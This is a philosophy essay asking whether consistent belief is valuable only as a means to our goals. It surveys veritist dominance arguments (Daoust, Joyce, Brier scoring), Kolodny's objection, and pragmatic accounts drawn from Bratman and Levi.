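# Is Consistent Belief Valuable Only as a Means to Our Goals?

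## What consistent belief is and how it could be valuable

A set of beliefs is consistent if they could all be true together. Someone who believes both that the museum opens on Mondays and that it does not has inconsistent beliefs, and almost everyone would say that this person's thinking has gone wrong. Philosophers still dispute why. The problem may be a failure to get at the truth, since at least one of the two beliefs is false. It may be practical, since the person might go to the museum on a Monday and find it closed. Or inconsistency may be a fault whatever its consequences.

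The dispute belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. If people should avoid contradictory beliefs only because consistency helps them get what they want, then someone with nothing to gain from consistency might have no reason to be consistent. In that case, other standards for belief, such as those against careless or unfounded beliefs, may also depend on people's goals.

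### Consistency and coherence

In *Coherence*, a survey of how philosophers use that word, Worsnip says that beliefs are inconsistent in the strict sense when, as a matter of deductive logic, they cannot all be true. Contradictory beliefs are a narrower class, pairs in which one is the negation of the other. The museum beliefs are contradictory, but many inconsistent sets contain no such pair.

Suppose Maria believes that a meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, that it is not on Monday, and that it is not on Tuesday. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot. For example, if the meeting is on Tuesday, the first two are true and the third is false. Daoust (2020), in *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*, works with a norm that forbids only believing both a claim and its negation, and Maria does not break it. She would break it if she combined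 her last two beliefs and concluded that the meeting is on neither day, because that conclusion is the negation of her first belief.

Inconsistency can be harder to notice in larger sets of beliefs. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, gives the case of a six-sided die. The seven claims are that the roll was not a 1, not a 2, and so on up to 6, and that it was one of those six numbers. They cannot all be true, but any six of them could be, so a person who compared beliefs two at a time would never find the inconsistency. Each claim is also highly probable, with a chance of at least five in six.

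So far belief has been all-or-nothing: Maria either believes that the meeting is on Monday or she does not. People also have degrees of confidence, and philosophers represent these as credences, numbers between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* lists both pictures among the ways to model a mind, one as a set of believed propositions, the other as a function from propositions to numbers. The counterpart of consistency for credences is coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability. Williams, in *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, states those laws as three conditions:

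- A logical truth has credence 1.
- If B follows from A, the credence in B is at least as high as the credence in A.
- If logic guarantees that C is true exactly when one and only one of A and B is true, the credence in C equals the credence in A plus the credence in B.

Worsnip's example of incoherence is a credence of 0.7 in some claim and 0.4 in its negation. Exactly one of the two must be true, so "one or the other" is a logical truth and should have credence 1. By the last condition, the two credences should then add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. A credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will rain or snow is also incoherent, because "rain or snow" follows from "rain".

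Coherent credences do not guarantee consistent beliefs. Suppose someone knows that a fair die has been rolled but hasn't seen the result. They can have a credence of 5/6 in each of the six claims of the form "the roll was not a 3", and a credence of 1 that the die landed on some number, without breaking any law of probability. But if believing something just means having a credence in it above, say, 0.8, this person has seven beliefs that cannot all be true. The lottery and preface paradoxes arise in the same way, since each of many beliefs looks reasonable although the whole set is inconsistent. So an argument that credences ought to be coherent does not by itself show that beliefs ought to be consistent.

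"Coherence" also has a looser sense, in which beliefs cohere when they support one another, whereas consistency requires only that they not conflict. Worsnip notes that believing the cat has muddy paws fits better with believing it has been outside than with believing it has not, though logic permits either combination. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) defend a view of this kind because a few unrelated attitudes may be free of conflict without being positively coherent.

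### Instrumental and final value

Something has instrumental value if it brings about something else of value, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* illustrates the difference with a pile of cash in a mattress and with good health. The cash is valuable only for what it can buy. Health also helps people do other things, but they value it for its own sake too. Since one thing can have both kinds of value, showing that consistency is useful would not show that it lacks final value.

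The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a series of questions to draw the same contrast. If we ask why it is good to help people in need, the answer is that it is good that they have what they need. If we ask why that is good, the answer is perhaps that it pleases them. At some point the answer has to be "it just is", and whatever is good in this way has value that does not derive from anything further. Much of the disagreement over consistency is about where these questions stop.

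Something can also lose its instrumental value. An annual medical examination is valuable because it catches illness early. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sylvia becomes immune to everything a doctor could diagnose, so her examinations no longer have that value. If consistency has only instrumental value, it could likewise have no value for some people, or at least in some of a person's beliefs.

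Many writers use "intrinsic" where others use "final", though the words can mean different things. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1996) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People may value it for its own sake because of its connection with her, even though that connection is not part of the dress itself. The contrast between ends and means is the one that matters for consistency.

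### Good beliefs and binding norms

Whether consistent beliefs are good to have is a different question from why a norm of consistency has any authority over believers, though discussions often confuse the two. Good eyesight is valuable, but nobody breaks a norm by being short-sighted. Conversely, many people think that a promise to a friend who has since died is still binding, even if keeping it benefits no one. Consistency could resemble either of these cases, or neither.

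In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard uses "norm" to mean something that specifies the conditions under which some behaviour is permitted, required or good. An epistemic norm does this for belief. It concerns what or how one ought to believe, as distinct from what it would be useful or kind to believe. This difference is familiar from ordinary conversation. In *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip describes a conversation set in July 2022 in which one person believes that the pandemic will be over within a year and another asks what reason there is to believe it. Someone who replied that the belief is comforting would have misunderstood the question.

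Côté-Bouchard separates what epistemic norms require from why anyone should follow them. Someone could know every rule of etiquette and still ask whether there is any reason to be polite, and the same question arises for a precisely stated norm of consistency. Worsnip cautions that one can hold that people ought to believe certain things whatever their goals without holding that true or rational beliefs have intrinsic value, since some facts about what one ought to do or believe may not depend on value at all.

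There is also room for disagreement about how strict the norm is. Williams distinguishes three grades:

- On the strictest view, every breach of a logical constraint breaks a norm.
- On a more relaxed view, which Williams ascribes to the philosopher John Broome, the norm holds generically, in the way that one ought not to jump off cliffs, although with a bear close behind, jumping may be the thing to do.
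- On the weakest view, which Williams ascribes to Niko Kolodny, there is no norm of consistency as such. Inconsistency is a sure sign that the believer has broken some other norm, such as the norm of believing in line with the evidence.

Kolodny holds that inconsistency always indicates that something is wrong, but that we have no reason to be consistent for its own sake.

### Truth, action, or neither

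Three accounts of why consistency matters compete.

Those who appeal to truth argue that if every belief in a set is true, the set is consistent, so an inconsistent set must contain at least one falsehood. Many of them are veritists, who hold that, from the epistemic point of view, only true belief has final value and only false belief has final disvalue. On this view, epistemic norms "earn their keep", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* puts it, by helping people form accurate beliefs. The mathematical version of the argument, which concerns credences, uses scoring rules to measure how far credences are from the truth. It shows that incoherent credences do worse than some coherent alternative however the world turns out.

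Others appeal to successful action. If a traveller books dinner believing that the train leaves at eight, and a taxi believing that it leaves at six, the two arrangements cannot both work. On this account, the norm of consistency has authority because following it helps people carry out their plans and get what they want. Epistemic instrumentalism extends this idea to all epistemic norms, holding that they have authority only because following them serves goals. Côté-Bouchard points out that these goals can be of any kind, so a wish to win recognition as a scientist would do as well as a love of truth.

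The remaining account is that consistency is required in its own right. Its defenders usually treat consistency as part of structural rationality, which means having attitudes that fit together, whether or not reasons support each of them. Daoust describes the thought behind this account, that even if someone is mistaken, unjustified and unreasonable, one might still say that "at least he or she is consistent", as if the person had met a separate obligation.

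It is hard to say why it should matter whether our beliefs fit together. Kolodny, whom Williams quotes, finds it "outlandish" to set "psychic tidiness" beside ends such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge, and in *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008) he calls the idea of coherence requirements a myth. Littlejohn, in *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?*, calls this the problem of pretty patterns: if beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, why should it matter whether they fit each other? The objection is strongest against those who give consistency final value, treating it as worth having for its own sake, like friendship. It is weaker against those who think the requirement binds us without resting on any value, though they still need to explain why it binds or defend leaving this unexplained.

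The appeal to truth is itself instrumental, since it treats consistency as a means to truth. It is still a weaker claim than the view that consistency is valuable only as a means to our goals. Veritists say that consistency is good because it helps us reach the truth, and they do not explain the value of truth by anything further, at least as far as epistemic value goes. Someone who thinks that only goals matter must add that truth is valuable only because true beliefs help people get what they want. Evidence that consistency leads to truth does not support that additional claim.

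Suppose a man reads in one old atlas that a river is 900 kilometres long and in another that it is 1,100, and believes both. He will never go there, and nothing he wants depends on the river's length. At least one of his beliefs is false, which a veritist considers a defect in itself. For someone who ties the norm of consistency to the man's goals, something is wrong only if the mistake frustrates one of those goals, perhaps a remote one.

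Truth can be among a person's goals. Worsnip distinguishes a general goal of believing truths, particular goals such as finding out when the café opens, and practical goals such as getting a coffee. When somebody wants the truth about a matter, the appeal to truth and the appeal to goals lead to the same conclusion. They differ on whether truth remains the standard for a belief when the believer has no interest in the truth.

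### How little consistency guarantees

Consistency is a weak standard, which is a problem for all three accounts. A man who believes that Madrid is in Italy, that whales are fish and that the Moon is larger than the Earth has logically consistent beliefs, but all three are false. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood and 0.01 in its negation satisfies the laws of probability.

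Becoming consistent can even make matters worse. Suppose Maria's meeting is in fact on Monday. Two of her three beliefs are then true, and the false one is that the meeting is not on Monday. She notices the inconsistency, gives up her true belief that it is not on Tuesday, and concludes that it is on Tuesday. Her beliefs are now consistent, but two of the three are false, and she will arrive a day late. The norm of consistency did not determine which belief she should drop.

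Daoust sets out a simple argument from truth. People ought to believe what is true, and truths are consistent with one another, so people ought to have some consistent set of beliefs, namely the true ones. But this argument gives no reason to favour the man whose beliefs about whales and the Moon are false but consistent over someone whose beliefs are just as false and also inconsistent. Broome suspects that the man has still met a genuine obligation, though according to Daoust, Broome has not found a satisfactory argument for it. Kolodny concludes that there is no reason to be consistent as such.

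## Consistency as a means to true belief

Those who defend consistency as a means to true belief can accept that consistent beliefs may all be false. They can still look for an alternative to holding two contradictory beliefs that would be better with respect to truth, whatever the facts are. If such an alternative exists, anyone who wants the truth has a reason to avoid the contradiction, even without knowing which of the two beliefs is false.

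### Believing a claim and its negation

One option dominates another if it does better however the world turns out. To apply this idea to beliefs, Daoust gives a true belief the value T, which is above 0, and a false belief the value F, which is below 0. Having no belief has the value 0. Someone wondering whether the museum opens on Mondays then has four options:

| What the person believes | Value if the museum opens on Mondays | Value if it does not |
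|---|---|---|
| That it opens | T | F |
| That it does not open | F | T |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | T + F | T + F |

A person who believes both a proposition and its negation is certain to have one true belief and one false one. If a true belief has value T = 1 and a false one has value F = −2, the total is −1 whichever of the two is true, whereas believing neither gives 0. Believing neither therefore dominates believing both, and it does so whenever an error counts for more than a truth, because T + F is then below 0. If errors and truths count equally, T + F is 0 and the two options tie. Daoust assumes that T is at most −F, which allows this tie, so the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that T is less than −F.

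Believing only that the museum opens does not dominate believing both, because it is better if the museum opens but worse if it doesn't, since F is lower than T + F. Someone with no information can therefore be sure of improving only by giving up both beliefs. Someone with a good guidebook will probably do better by keeping the belief it supports, but the reason is the evidence, not dominance. The argument also covers only direct contradictions, since in a larger inconsistent set, such as the seven beliefs about the die, the true beliefs can outweigh the false one.

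### Does an error count for more than a truth?

The philosopher William James observed that people who want to be accurate have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who cared only about the first would believe everything, including contradictions, while someone who cared only about the second would believe nothing. James thought the right balance was largely a matter of temperament, but the argument against contradictory beliefs works only if avoiding errors matters more than believing truths.

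Daoust defends this assumption with an example from the philosopher Kevin Dorst. A rational person who is asked how a fair coin will land believes neither that it will land heads nor that it will land tails. If truths counted for more than errors, she would do better to believe both, because one belief would be true and the other false. Dorst concludes that errors must count for more.

Steinberger (2018), in *Accuracy and epistemic conservatism*, agrees that believing neither heads nor tails seems right, but argues that those who think truth is the only epistemic value cannot justify that judgment. We must decide how to weigh truths against errors before we can measure how accurate a set of beliefs is, so accuracy cannot settle the weights. If truths are weighted more heavily, believing both heads and tails is more accurate than believing neither, however the coin lands.

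Steinberger points out that philosophers who derive norms from accuracy generally accept that a set of beliefs like the seven about the die can be rational, even though one of them is bound to be false. So they need another reason to say that believing both is wrong. Perhaps nobody should believe anything without enough evidence, but these philosophers would have to derive that norm from accuracy too, and Steinberger doubts that they can. Even if accuracy did require a credence of 0.5 in heads, someone who gave truths more weight would still expect to do best by believing both.

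The weights determine how probable a claim has to be before it is worth believing. If a claim has probability x, believing it has an expected value of xT + (1 − x)F, which is above 0 when x is greater than −F/(T − F). If an error counts four times as much as a truth, the threshold is 0.8. If a truth counts twice as much as an error, the threshold is one third, so both "heads" and "tails" are worth believing about a fair coin toss. The threshold is above one half exactly when errors count for more than truths.

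This gives the assumption some support that doesn't depend on contradictions. It is plausible that people should believe a claim only if it is more likely true than false. But that is a view about how belief should respond to evidence, and Steinberger seems right that it doesn't follow from the value of truth. Choosing the weights to rule out contradictions would be circular, since the weights are supposed to explain what is wrong with contradictions. And if people may set the weights by what they stand to lose from a mistake, the appeal to truth starts to depend on their goals.

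### Joyce's argument for credences

The most influential version of the argument concerns credences. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) wanted to show that credences should obey the laws of probability without appealing to the practical disadvantages of breaking them. Unlike all-or-nothing beliefs, which are either right or wrong, credences can be nearly right. Joyce compares them to estimates. If a baseball player gets five hits, an estimate of three was better than an estimate of two, though both were wrong as guesses at the exact number. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. On this view, a rational person tries to make these estimates as accurate as possible. Williams sees the argument as a way to explain the value of consistency by the value of true belief, so that nobody has to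 accept the authority of logic as a brute fact.

To compare estimates, one needs a scoring rule, a formula that gives a set of credences a penalty depending on what is true. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For each claim, one takes the difference between the credence and the truth value and squares it, then adds up the results. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it will not. The penalty is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20 if it rains and 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.00 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have had penalties of 0.18 and 0.98. They are coherent, and they do better by 0.02 in either case. (Joyce averages the squares instead of adding them, which halves these figures but changes no ranking.)

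A graph shows why this always works. With the credence in rain on the horizontal axis and the credence in no rain on the vertical axis, each pair of credences is a point. The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from a point to the corner for the actual outcome. The perpendicular from an incoherent point such as (0.6, 0.2) meets the line at (0.7, 0.3). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original point to either corner equals the squared distance to (0.7, 0.3) plus the squared distance from there to the corner. Moving to (0.7, 0.3) therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount whichever outcome occurs.

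With more claims, the graph has more dimensions, and the coherent sets of credences fill a solid shape without dents, whose corners are the possible outcomes. An incoherent set is a point outside the shape, and the nearest point of the shape is closer to every corner than the incoherent set is. No set is closer to every corner than a coherent one, because someone with coherent credences expects them to have a lower Brier penalty than any others, which would be impossible if some other set were certain to do better.

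The Brier score gives a result much like Daoust's when applied to contradictions. A person who is certain both that it will rain and that it will not has one perfect credence and one as wrong as possible, so the penalty is 1 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 in each, the penalty is 0.5 either way. This result does not require the assumption that an error counts for more than a truth. Squaring has a similar effect to that assumption, because it penalizes one large error more than two errors half its size.

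### What a measure of inaccuracy must be like

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had already proved this result for the Brier score. De Finetti imagined a player who cares only about money and has to pay the score as a fine. Since such a player wants to keep the money under any system of fines, de Finetti could pick whichever one he liked. Joyce had no such freedom. People who care about truth have no reason to reduce a penalty unless it really measures distance from the truth, so the argument needs premises about what such a measure must be like. Joyce gave six:

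- The penalty is never negative, changes only slightly when the credences change slightly, and grows without limit as a number moves further from the truth value.
- It depends only on the credences and on which claims are true.
- If one credence moves closer to the truth and the others stay the same, the penalty falls.
- Credences at equal distances from the truth have equal penalties, whichever claims happen to be true.
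- If two different sets of credences have the same penalty, the set halfway between them has a lower one.
- If two sets have the same penalty, a compromise closer to one of them has the same penalty as a compromise equally close to the other.

Joyce proved that on any measure meeting these conditions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it. The proof again uses the nearest coherent point, but with a more general notion of distance.

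The premise about moving one credence closer to the truth excludes calibration, a standard that some earlier writers used. Credences are well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims held with credence 0.7 are true. Suppose that two of four claims are true. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in all four is perfectly calibrated. Someone with a credence of 1 in both truths, 0.1 in one falsehood and 0 in the other is slightly miscalibrated, despite being much closer to the truth about every claim.

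Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, states the result in its standard modern form. For a finite set of claims and a broad family of scores that includes the Brier score, a set of credences is undominated if and only if it is coherent. Every incoherent set is dominated by a coherent set that is itself undominated. This matters because being dominated would be no great fault if every alternative were dominated too.

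With infinitely many claims, coherence is no longer enough. Suppose someone has picked a whole number, and another person gives a credence of 0 to "it is at most 1", "it is at most 2", and so on forever. Kelley counts these credences as coherent, yet whatever the number is, all but finitely many of the claims are true, so the Brier penalty is infinite. Incoherent credences still lose to coherent ones, though sometimes only in the weaker sense that the coherent ones never do worse and sometimes do better. People have finitely many opinions, so the limitation matters little for them.

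### Objections to the choice of score

In a later paper, *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce concedes that the 1998 premises were stronger than necessary and not all well justified. The philosophers Patrick Maher and Allan Gibbard had objected to the last premise, about compromises, and Gibbard also rejected the premise about equal distances.

As an alternative to the Brier score, Maher proposed adding up the distances from the truth without squaring them. Incoherent credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain then get a penalty of 0.6 if it rains and 1.4 if it doesn't, and so do coherent credences of 0.7 and 0.3. For any claim and its negation, the penalties in the two outcomes add up to 2. A pair of credences with a lower penalty than another pair in one outcome therefore has a higher penalty in the other, so no pair dominates another and the argument against incoherence fails.

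Joyce answers with the example of a fair die. Someone with a credence of 1/6 in each face has an unsquared penalty of 10/6, which is 5/6 for the face that comes up and 1/6 for each of the other five. Someone who gives each face a credence of 0 has a penalty of only 1. So however the die lands, the unsquared measure favours being certain that it will land on no face. The Brier score favours the sensible credences, with a penalty of 5/6 compared with 1 for the absurd ones. The unsquared measure also encourages overconfidence. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain would minimise their expected unsquared penalty by becoming certain of rain, but would minimise their expected Brier penalty by staying at 0.7.

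These are good reasons to reject Maher's measure, and Joyce builds a new proof on them. It drops most of the 1998 premises and assumes instead that no other set of credences does at least as well as a coherent set in every possible outcome. With a few other conditions, such as that moving closer to the truth lowers the penalty, this implies that every incoherent set is dominated by a coherent one. The new premise partly favours coherence from the start, as a sceptic might complain, since it assumes that coherent sets are not dominated. But it does not assume that incoherent sets are. Joyce supports the premise by pointing out that someone could know the objective chances and ought then to match their credences to them. As with Dorst's coin, a judgement about evidence helps to decide how accuracy should be measured.

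The Brier score also has awkward results. Suppose Alice committed a crime, and a detective has credences of 1/7 that Alice did it, 3/7 that Bob did and 3/7 that Carol did. The penalty is 54/49, or about 1.10. The detective then rules out Carol and raises the other credences in proportion, to 1/4 for Alice and 3/4 for Bob. The penalty rises to 1.125, even though the detective has learned something true. Defenders of the score can reply that the detective is now much more confident in a false accusation. But critics think that ruling out a false possibility should never increase the penalty. Similar cases arise for the other standard scores.

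Even if incoherent credences do badly on every reasonable score, which credences would be better may depend on the score. Joyce illustrates this objection, which comes from Aaron Bronfman, with an analogy. Suppose that according to one theory of well-being, a Bostonian would be better off in Sydney but worse off in the Australian town of Coober Pedy, and that according to another, the reverse is true. Both theories imply that some place in Australia is better than Boston, but it doesn't follow that the Bostonian should move to Australia. Joyce replies that the problem disappears if one score is correct in each context, even if nobody knows which it is. This is plausible if "accuracy" means something definite, but the disputes about scores make it hard to be confident that it does.

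Kelley's result also holds when claims that matter more are given more weight, provided that every claim has a weight above zero. If the weights reflected only what a person cared about, some would be zero. Someone with no interest in whether a claim's negation is true could then have any credence in the negation without a penalty, so incoherence between their credences in the claim and its negation would no longer matter. The result therefore applies to everyone only if truth about every claim has some value.

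### Coherent error and incoherent near-truth

Many psychologists treat coherence as the test of rational thinking. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, object that it can be a poor guide to how well beliefs fit the world. Their example is the belief that HIV does not cause AIDS. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in this claim and 0.01 in its negation is perfectly coherent. In South Africa, the Mbeki government held a similar belief and did not introduce a timely treatment programme, which by one estimate cost some 330,000 lives. Credences of 0.999 that HIV causes AIDS and 0.01 that it does not are incoherent, because they add up to 1.009, but they would have led to treatment. The Brier score makes the comparison exact:

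| Credence that HIV causes AIDS | Credence that it does not | Penalty if it does | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.9602 | 0.0002 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.000101 | 1.978101 |
| 0.9945 | 0.0055 | 0.0000605 | 1.9780605 |

HIV does cause AIDS, so the coherent denial has a penalty about 19,000 times that of the incoherent but nearly correct credences. This does not refute Joyce, because the coherent credences 0.9945 and 0.0055 have a penalty 0.0000405 lower than the incoherent 0.999 and 0.01, whether or not HIV causes AIDS. Joyce's result is that each incoherent set does worse than some coherent set. It does not imply that incoherent sets generally do worse than coherent ones, and most of the coherent alternatives here are far less accurate.

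The figures also show that coherence may matter much less than the evidence. Becoming coherent in this way reduces inaccuracy by 0.0000405, while giving up the denial for the incoherent credences reduces it by about 1.96, some 48,000 times as much. The denier's credences of 0.01 and 0.99 are coherent and nothing dominates them, so dominance gives the denier no reason to reconsider.

Dominance also doesn't determine how to repair incoherent credences. A doctor with strong evidence for the credence of 0.999 would naturally lower the other one to 0.001. Given the facts, this is even more accurate, with a penalty of only 0.000002. But it does not dominate the original pair, because if HIV did not cause AIDS, its penalty would be 1.996002 instead of 1.978101. The coherent pairs that do dominate have a first credence between about 0.9929 and 0.9945, so someone who insisted on a sure improvement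 would have to become less confident in a well-supported truth. Steinberger points out that, in general, dominance rules out an option without showing what should replace it.

### Kolodny's objection and Daoust's reply

Kolodny objects to a norm of consistency. He argues that someone deciding what to believe should care about what is likely to be true, given the evidence, which is a different question from whether their beliefs are consistent. In a passage that Daoust quotes, Kolodny writes that "formal coherence may as soon lead one away from, as toward, the true".

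Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that the museum opens on Mondays, and that a true belief is worth 1 (T) and a false one −2 (F). Believing that it opens then has an expected value of 0.85, believing neither has 0, believing both has −1, and believing only that it does not open has −1.85. Someone who believes both and restores consistency by dropping the well-supported belief therefore ends up worse off. Daoust notes that measuring success in other ways, such as by the ratio of true to false beliefs, doesn't avoid this problem.

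Kolodny and the defenders of dominance arguments share the veritist view of epistemic value, but Kolodny concludes that there is no reason to be consistent, while the others conclude that people ought to be. To solve this puzzle, Daoust distinguishes the norm that people ought not to be inconsistent from the norm that they ought to be consistent. Dominance arguments support the norm against inconsistency, but a reason against one option need not be a reason for each of the alternatives. For example, a conclusive reason not to drink gin is no reason to drink petrol instead.

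Daoust takes the underlying idea from the philosopher Justin Snedegar. An aim gives a reason against an option only if some alternative serves the aim better, and a reason for an option only if that option serves the aim best. Someone who believes neither claim about the museum is certain to do better than someone who believes both, so the aim of truth gives a reason against believing both. But if the museum does open, believing only that it doesn't is consistent and yet the worst option, so the aim of truth gives no reason for it.

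One objection is that the consistent options could be grouped together, leaving just two options, consistency and inconsistency. A reason against one would then be a reason for the other. Daoust replies that this hides the differences that concern Kolodny, since some consistent options have nothing to be said for them. Another objection is that anyone who ought to avoid a dominated set of beliefs has a reason to adopt the set that dominates it, which is consistent. Daoust accepts that this may be so, but the reason is only for that set, not for consistency in all its forms.

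### Does the reply succeed?

Daoust's two norms differ in what can be said for the various ways of following them. The distinction can look merely verbal, because anyone who avoids inconsistency is consistent, and so it is impossible to follow one norm while breaking the other. But it shows how Kolodny's objection and the dominance argument can both be sound. It also fits the HIV example, in which there is something wrong with the incoherent credences although nothing counts in favour of the coherent denial.

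The reply does little to support those who, like Broome, suspect that a consistent man with false beliefs has met a real obligation. On Daoust's account he has avoided one fault, much as the petrol drinker has avoided gin. If consistency had final value, there would be something good about his beliefs, but the dominance argument gives no reason to think there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* uses dominance to answer the view that coherence is valuable apart from accuracy. If incoherent credences are always less accurate than they could be, the pursuit of accuracy already explains what is wrong with them.

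Kolodny could also question whether a norm against inconsistency adds anything to the norm of following the evidence. When errors count for more than truths, believing neither a claim nor its negation always has a higher value than believing both, whatever the evidence. Someone who followed the evidence perfectly would therefore never believe both, so a separate norm against contradiction would never change what they believed. The argument also leaves out side effects. *Instrumental Justification of Epistemic Coherence Requirements* (Phillips 2015) considers apparent cases in which being incoherent is the best way to achieve epistemic goals.

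But nobody follows the evidence perfectly, and people can sometimes find a contradiction in their beliefs without any new evidence. A visitor who notices that she believes both claims about the museum can work out, before opening a guidebook, that she would do better to suspend judgement until she has checked one. This gives consistency a modest value, which depends entirely on the value of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

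The dominance argument applies even to a man who believes two different lengths for a river he will never visit. At most one of his beliefs is true, so if a false belief is worse than a true one is good, he would do better to have neither. But the argument cannot show that he has any reason to care, because one of its premises is that a false belief is bad even when it does the believer no harm.

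## Consistency as a means to successful action

One practical reason false beliefs matter is that people act on what they believe, so someone who believes something false is less likely to get what they want. As Tamminga (2003) recalls in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, the nineteenth-century psychologist Alexander Bain defined belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act", and the first American pragmatists built on this definition. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer", a phrase that *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey's work, takes up. Inconsistent beliefs are a poor guide to action, like a map that puts the station in two places, even for someone who does not value consistency for its own sake.

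### How a contradiction can spoil a plan

Suppose Tom is spending the day in a city an hour by train from his home. He reads on a poster that the last train leaves at nine in the evening, a waiter tells him it leaves at ten, and he believes both.

One danger is that the steps of Tom's plan may conflict. In the afternoon, relying on the poster, he asks his brother to meet him at his home station at ten. Later, relying on what the waiter said, he buys a ticket for a concert that ends at half past nine. If the last train leaves at nine, he is stranded. If it leaves at ten, his brother has to wait an hour. His arrangements fail whichever belief is true, because he relied on both. If he had relied on only one of them all day, his arrangements would have worked as long as that belief was true.

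Tom may also waste effort on hedging. If he senses that something is wrong, he might reserve a hotel room he probably won't need. Such hedging doesn't always result from a contradiction, because someone with a credence of 0.5 in each departure time is coherent and might sensibly reserve the same room. Hedging is wasteful when Tom could have settled the matter more easily, for example by checking a timetable.

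His beliefs also don't settle what he should do. At half past eight, one is a reason to leave for the station and the other is a reason to stay. What he does will depend on which belief happens to come to mind, so a chance remark about the poster could change his decision.

Finally, other people can exploit him. A companion who has heard Tom assert both times could get him to bet on each, risking £2 to win £1. At most one bet can win, so Tom is sure to lose at least £1 overall.

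These harms arise only when both beliefs affect the same decision, or decisions that depend on each other. Consistency also doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes. If the poster is right, Tom would certainly have missed the train had he believed only the waiter, whereas believing both gives him some chance of catching it. Unlike an ordinary mistake, though, a contradiction can make plans fail whatever the facts are.

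### Plans that have to fit together

Bratman writes in *Two Faces of Intention* that we are "planning creatures". We decide in advance what to do, sometimes by choosing between equally attractive options, and these decisions guide what we do later and coordinate our activities over time. Tom might not mind whether he visits his brother on Saturday or Sunday, but once he has chosen Saturday, he can buy a ticket and his brother can keep the day free. Such arrangements are useful only if people can carry out all the parts together.

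*Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, a set of notes on Bratman's work, states what Bratman calls the Strong Consistency Principle, under which a rational person's intentions must fit together into a plan that is consistent with their beliefs. Tom cannot satisfy this principle if it is taken literally, because his two beliefs about the train are inconsistent with each other and so no plan is consistent with both. Even his intention to buy a newspaper on Tuesday violates it. A more plausible principle requires a plan to be consistent only with the beliefs it relies on. But then the need for workable plans does not give people a reason to make all their beliefs consistent.

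Bratman (1992) further weakens the connection between consistent belief and successful action. People often plan from what they accept in a particular context, which may leave out some of their beliefs and include things they do not believe. If missing the train would be a disaster, Tom can assume that it leaves at nine while he plans his evening. He will get home even if he keeps both beliefs, because he needs only a consistent set of assumptions for the evening.

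Philosophers also disagree about whether the need for consistent plans explains the need for consistent beliefs, or the reverse. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, describes cognitivism, the view that the requirements on plans really apply to the beliefs that go with them. Some cognitivists think that intentions are beliefs, and therefore that conflicting intentions are inconsistent beliefs. If they are right, it would be circular to explain why beliefs should be consistent by saying that plans should be.

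Bratman argues against cognitivism and connects the norms for plans with self-governance. According to Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he holds that people govern their own lives only if they have a "suitably coherent practical standpoint". This requirement may give people a reason to have consistent intentions even when conflicting ones would do no harm. It applies to beliefs only to the extent that they affect what a person intends.

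### Levi on what is possible

Isaac Levi, a pragmatist philosopher, makes the stronger claim that someone with inconsistent beliefs has no basis for choosing anything. As Tamminga explains, Levi thinks a claim is a serious possibility for a person if and only if it is consistent with everything they fully believe. If Tom fully believes that the last train leaves at nine, he decides what to do by ignoring the possibility that it leaves at ten, rather than by giving it a small probability.

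Levi holds that people are committed to everything that follows from their full beliefs. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Tom believes both that the last train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten. From the first belief, he can infer that either the train leaves at nine or the concert hall is on the Moon. The second belief commits him to the claim that the train does not leave at nine, and so to the claim that the concert hall is on the Moon. The same steps lead to any other claim and to its negation, so no claim is consistent with his beliefs and nothing is a serious possibility for him.

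This matters for action because people compare options by their expected values, which depend on how probable the possible outcomes are. Levi (2005) holds in *Degrees of Belief* that no probabilities are permissible for someone whose full beliefs are inconsistent. Tom therefore cannot work out whether leaving or staying is better.

Levi thinks that even careful people can end up with inconsistent beliefs by relying on sources they have good reason to trust. Tom can then restore consistency in three ways. He can stop trusting the waiter and go back to believing the poster, believe the waiter instead of the poster, or give up both beliefs and look for a timetable.

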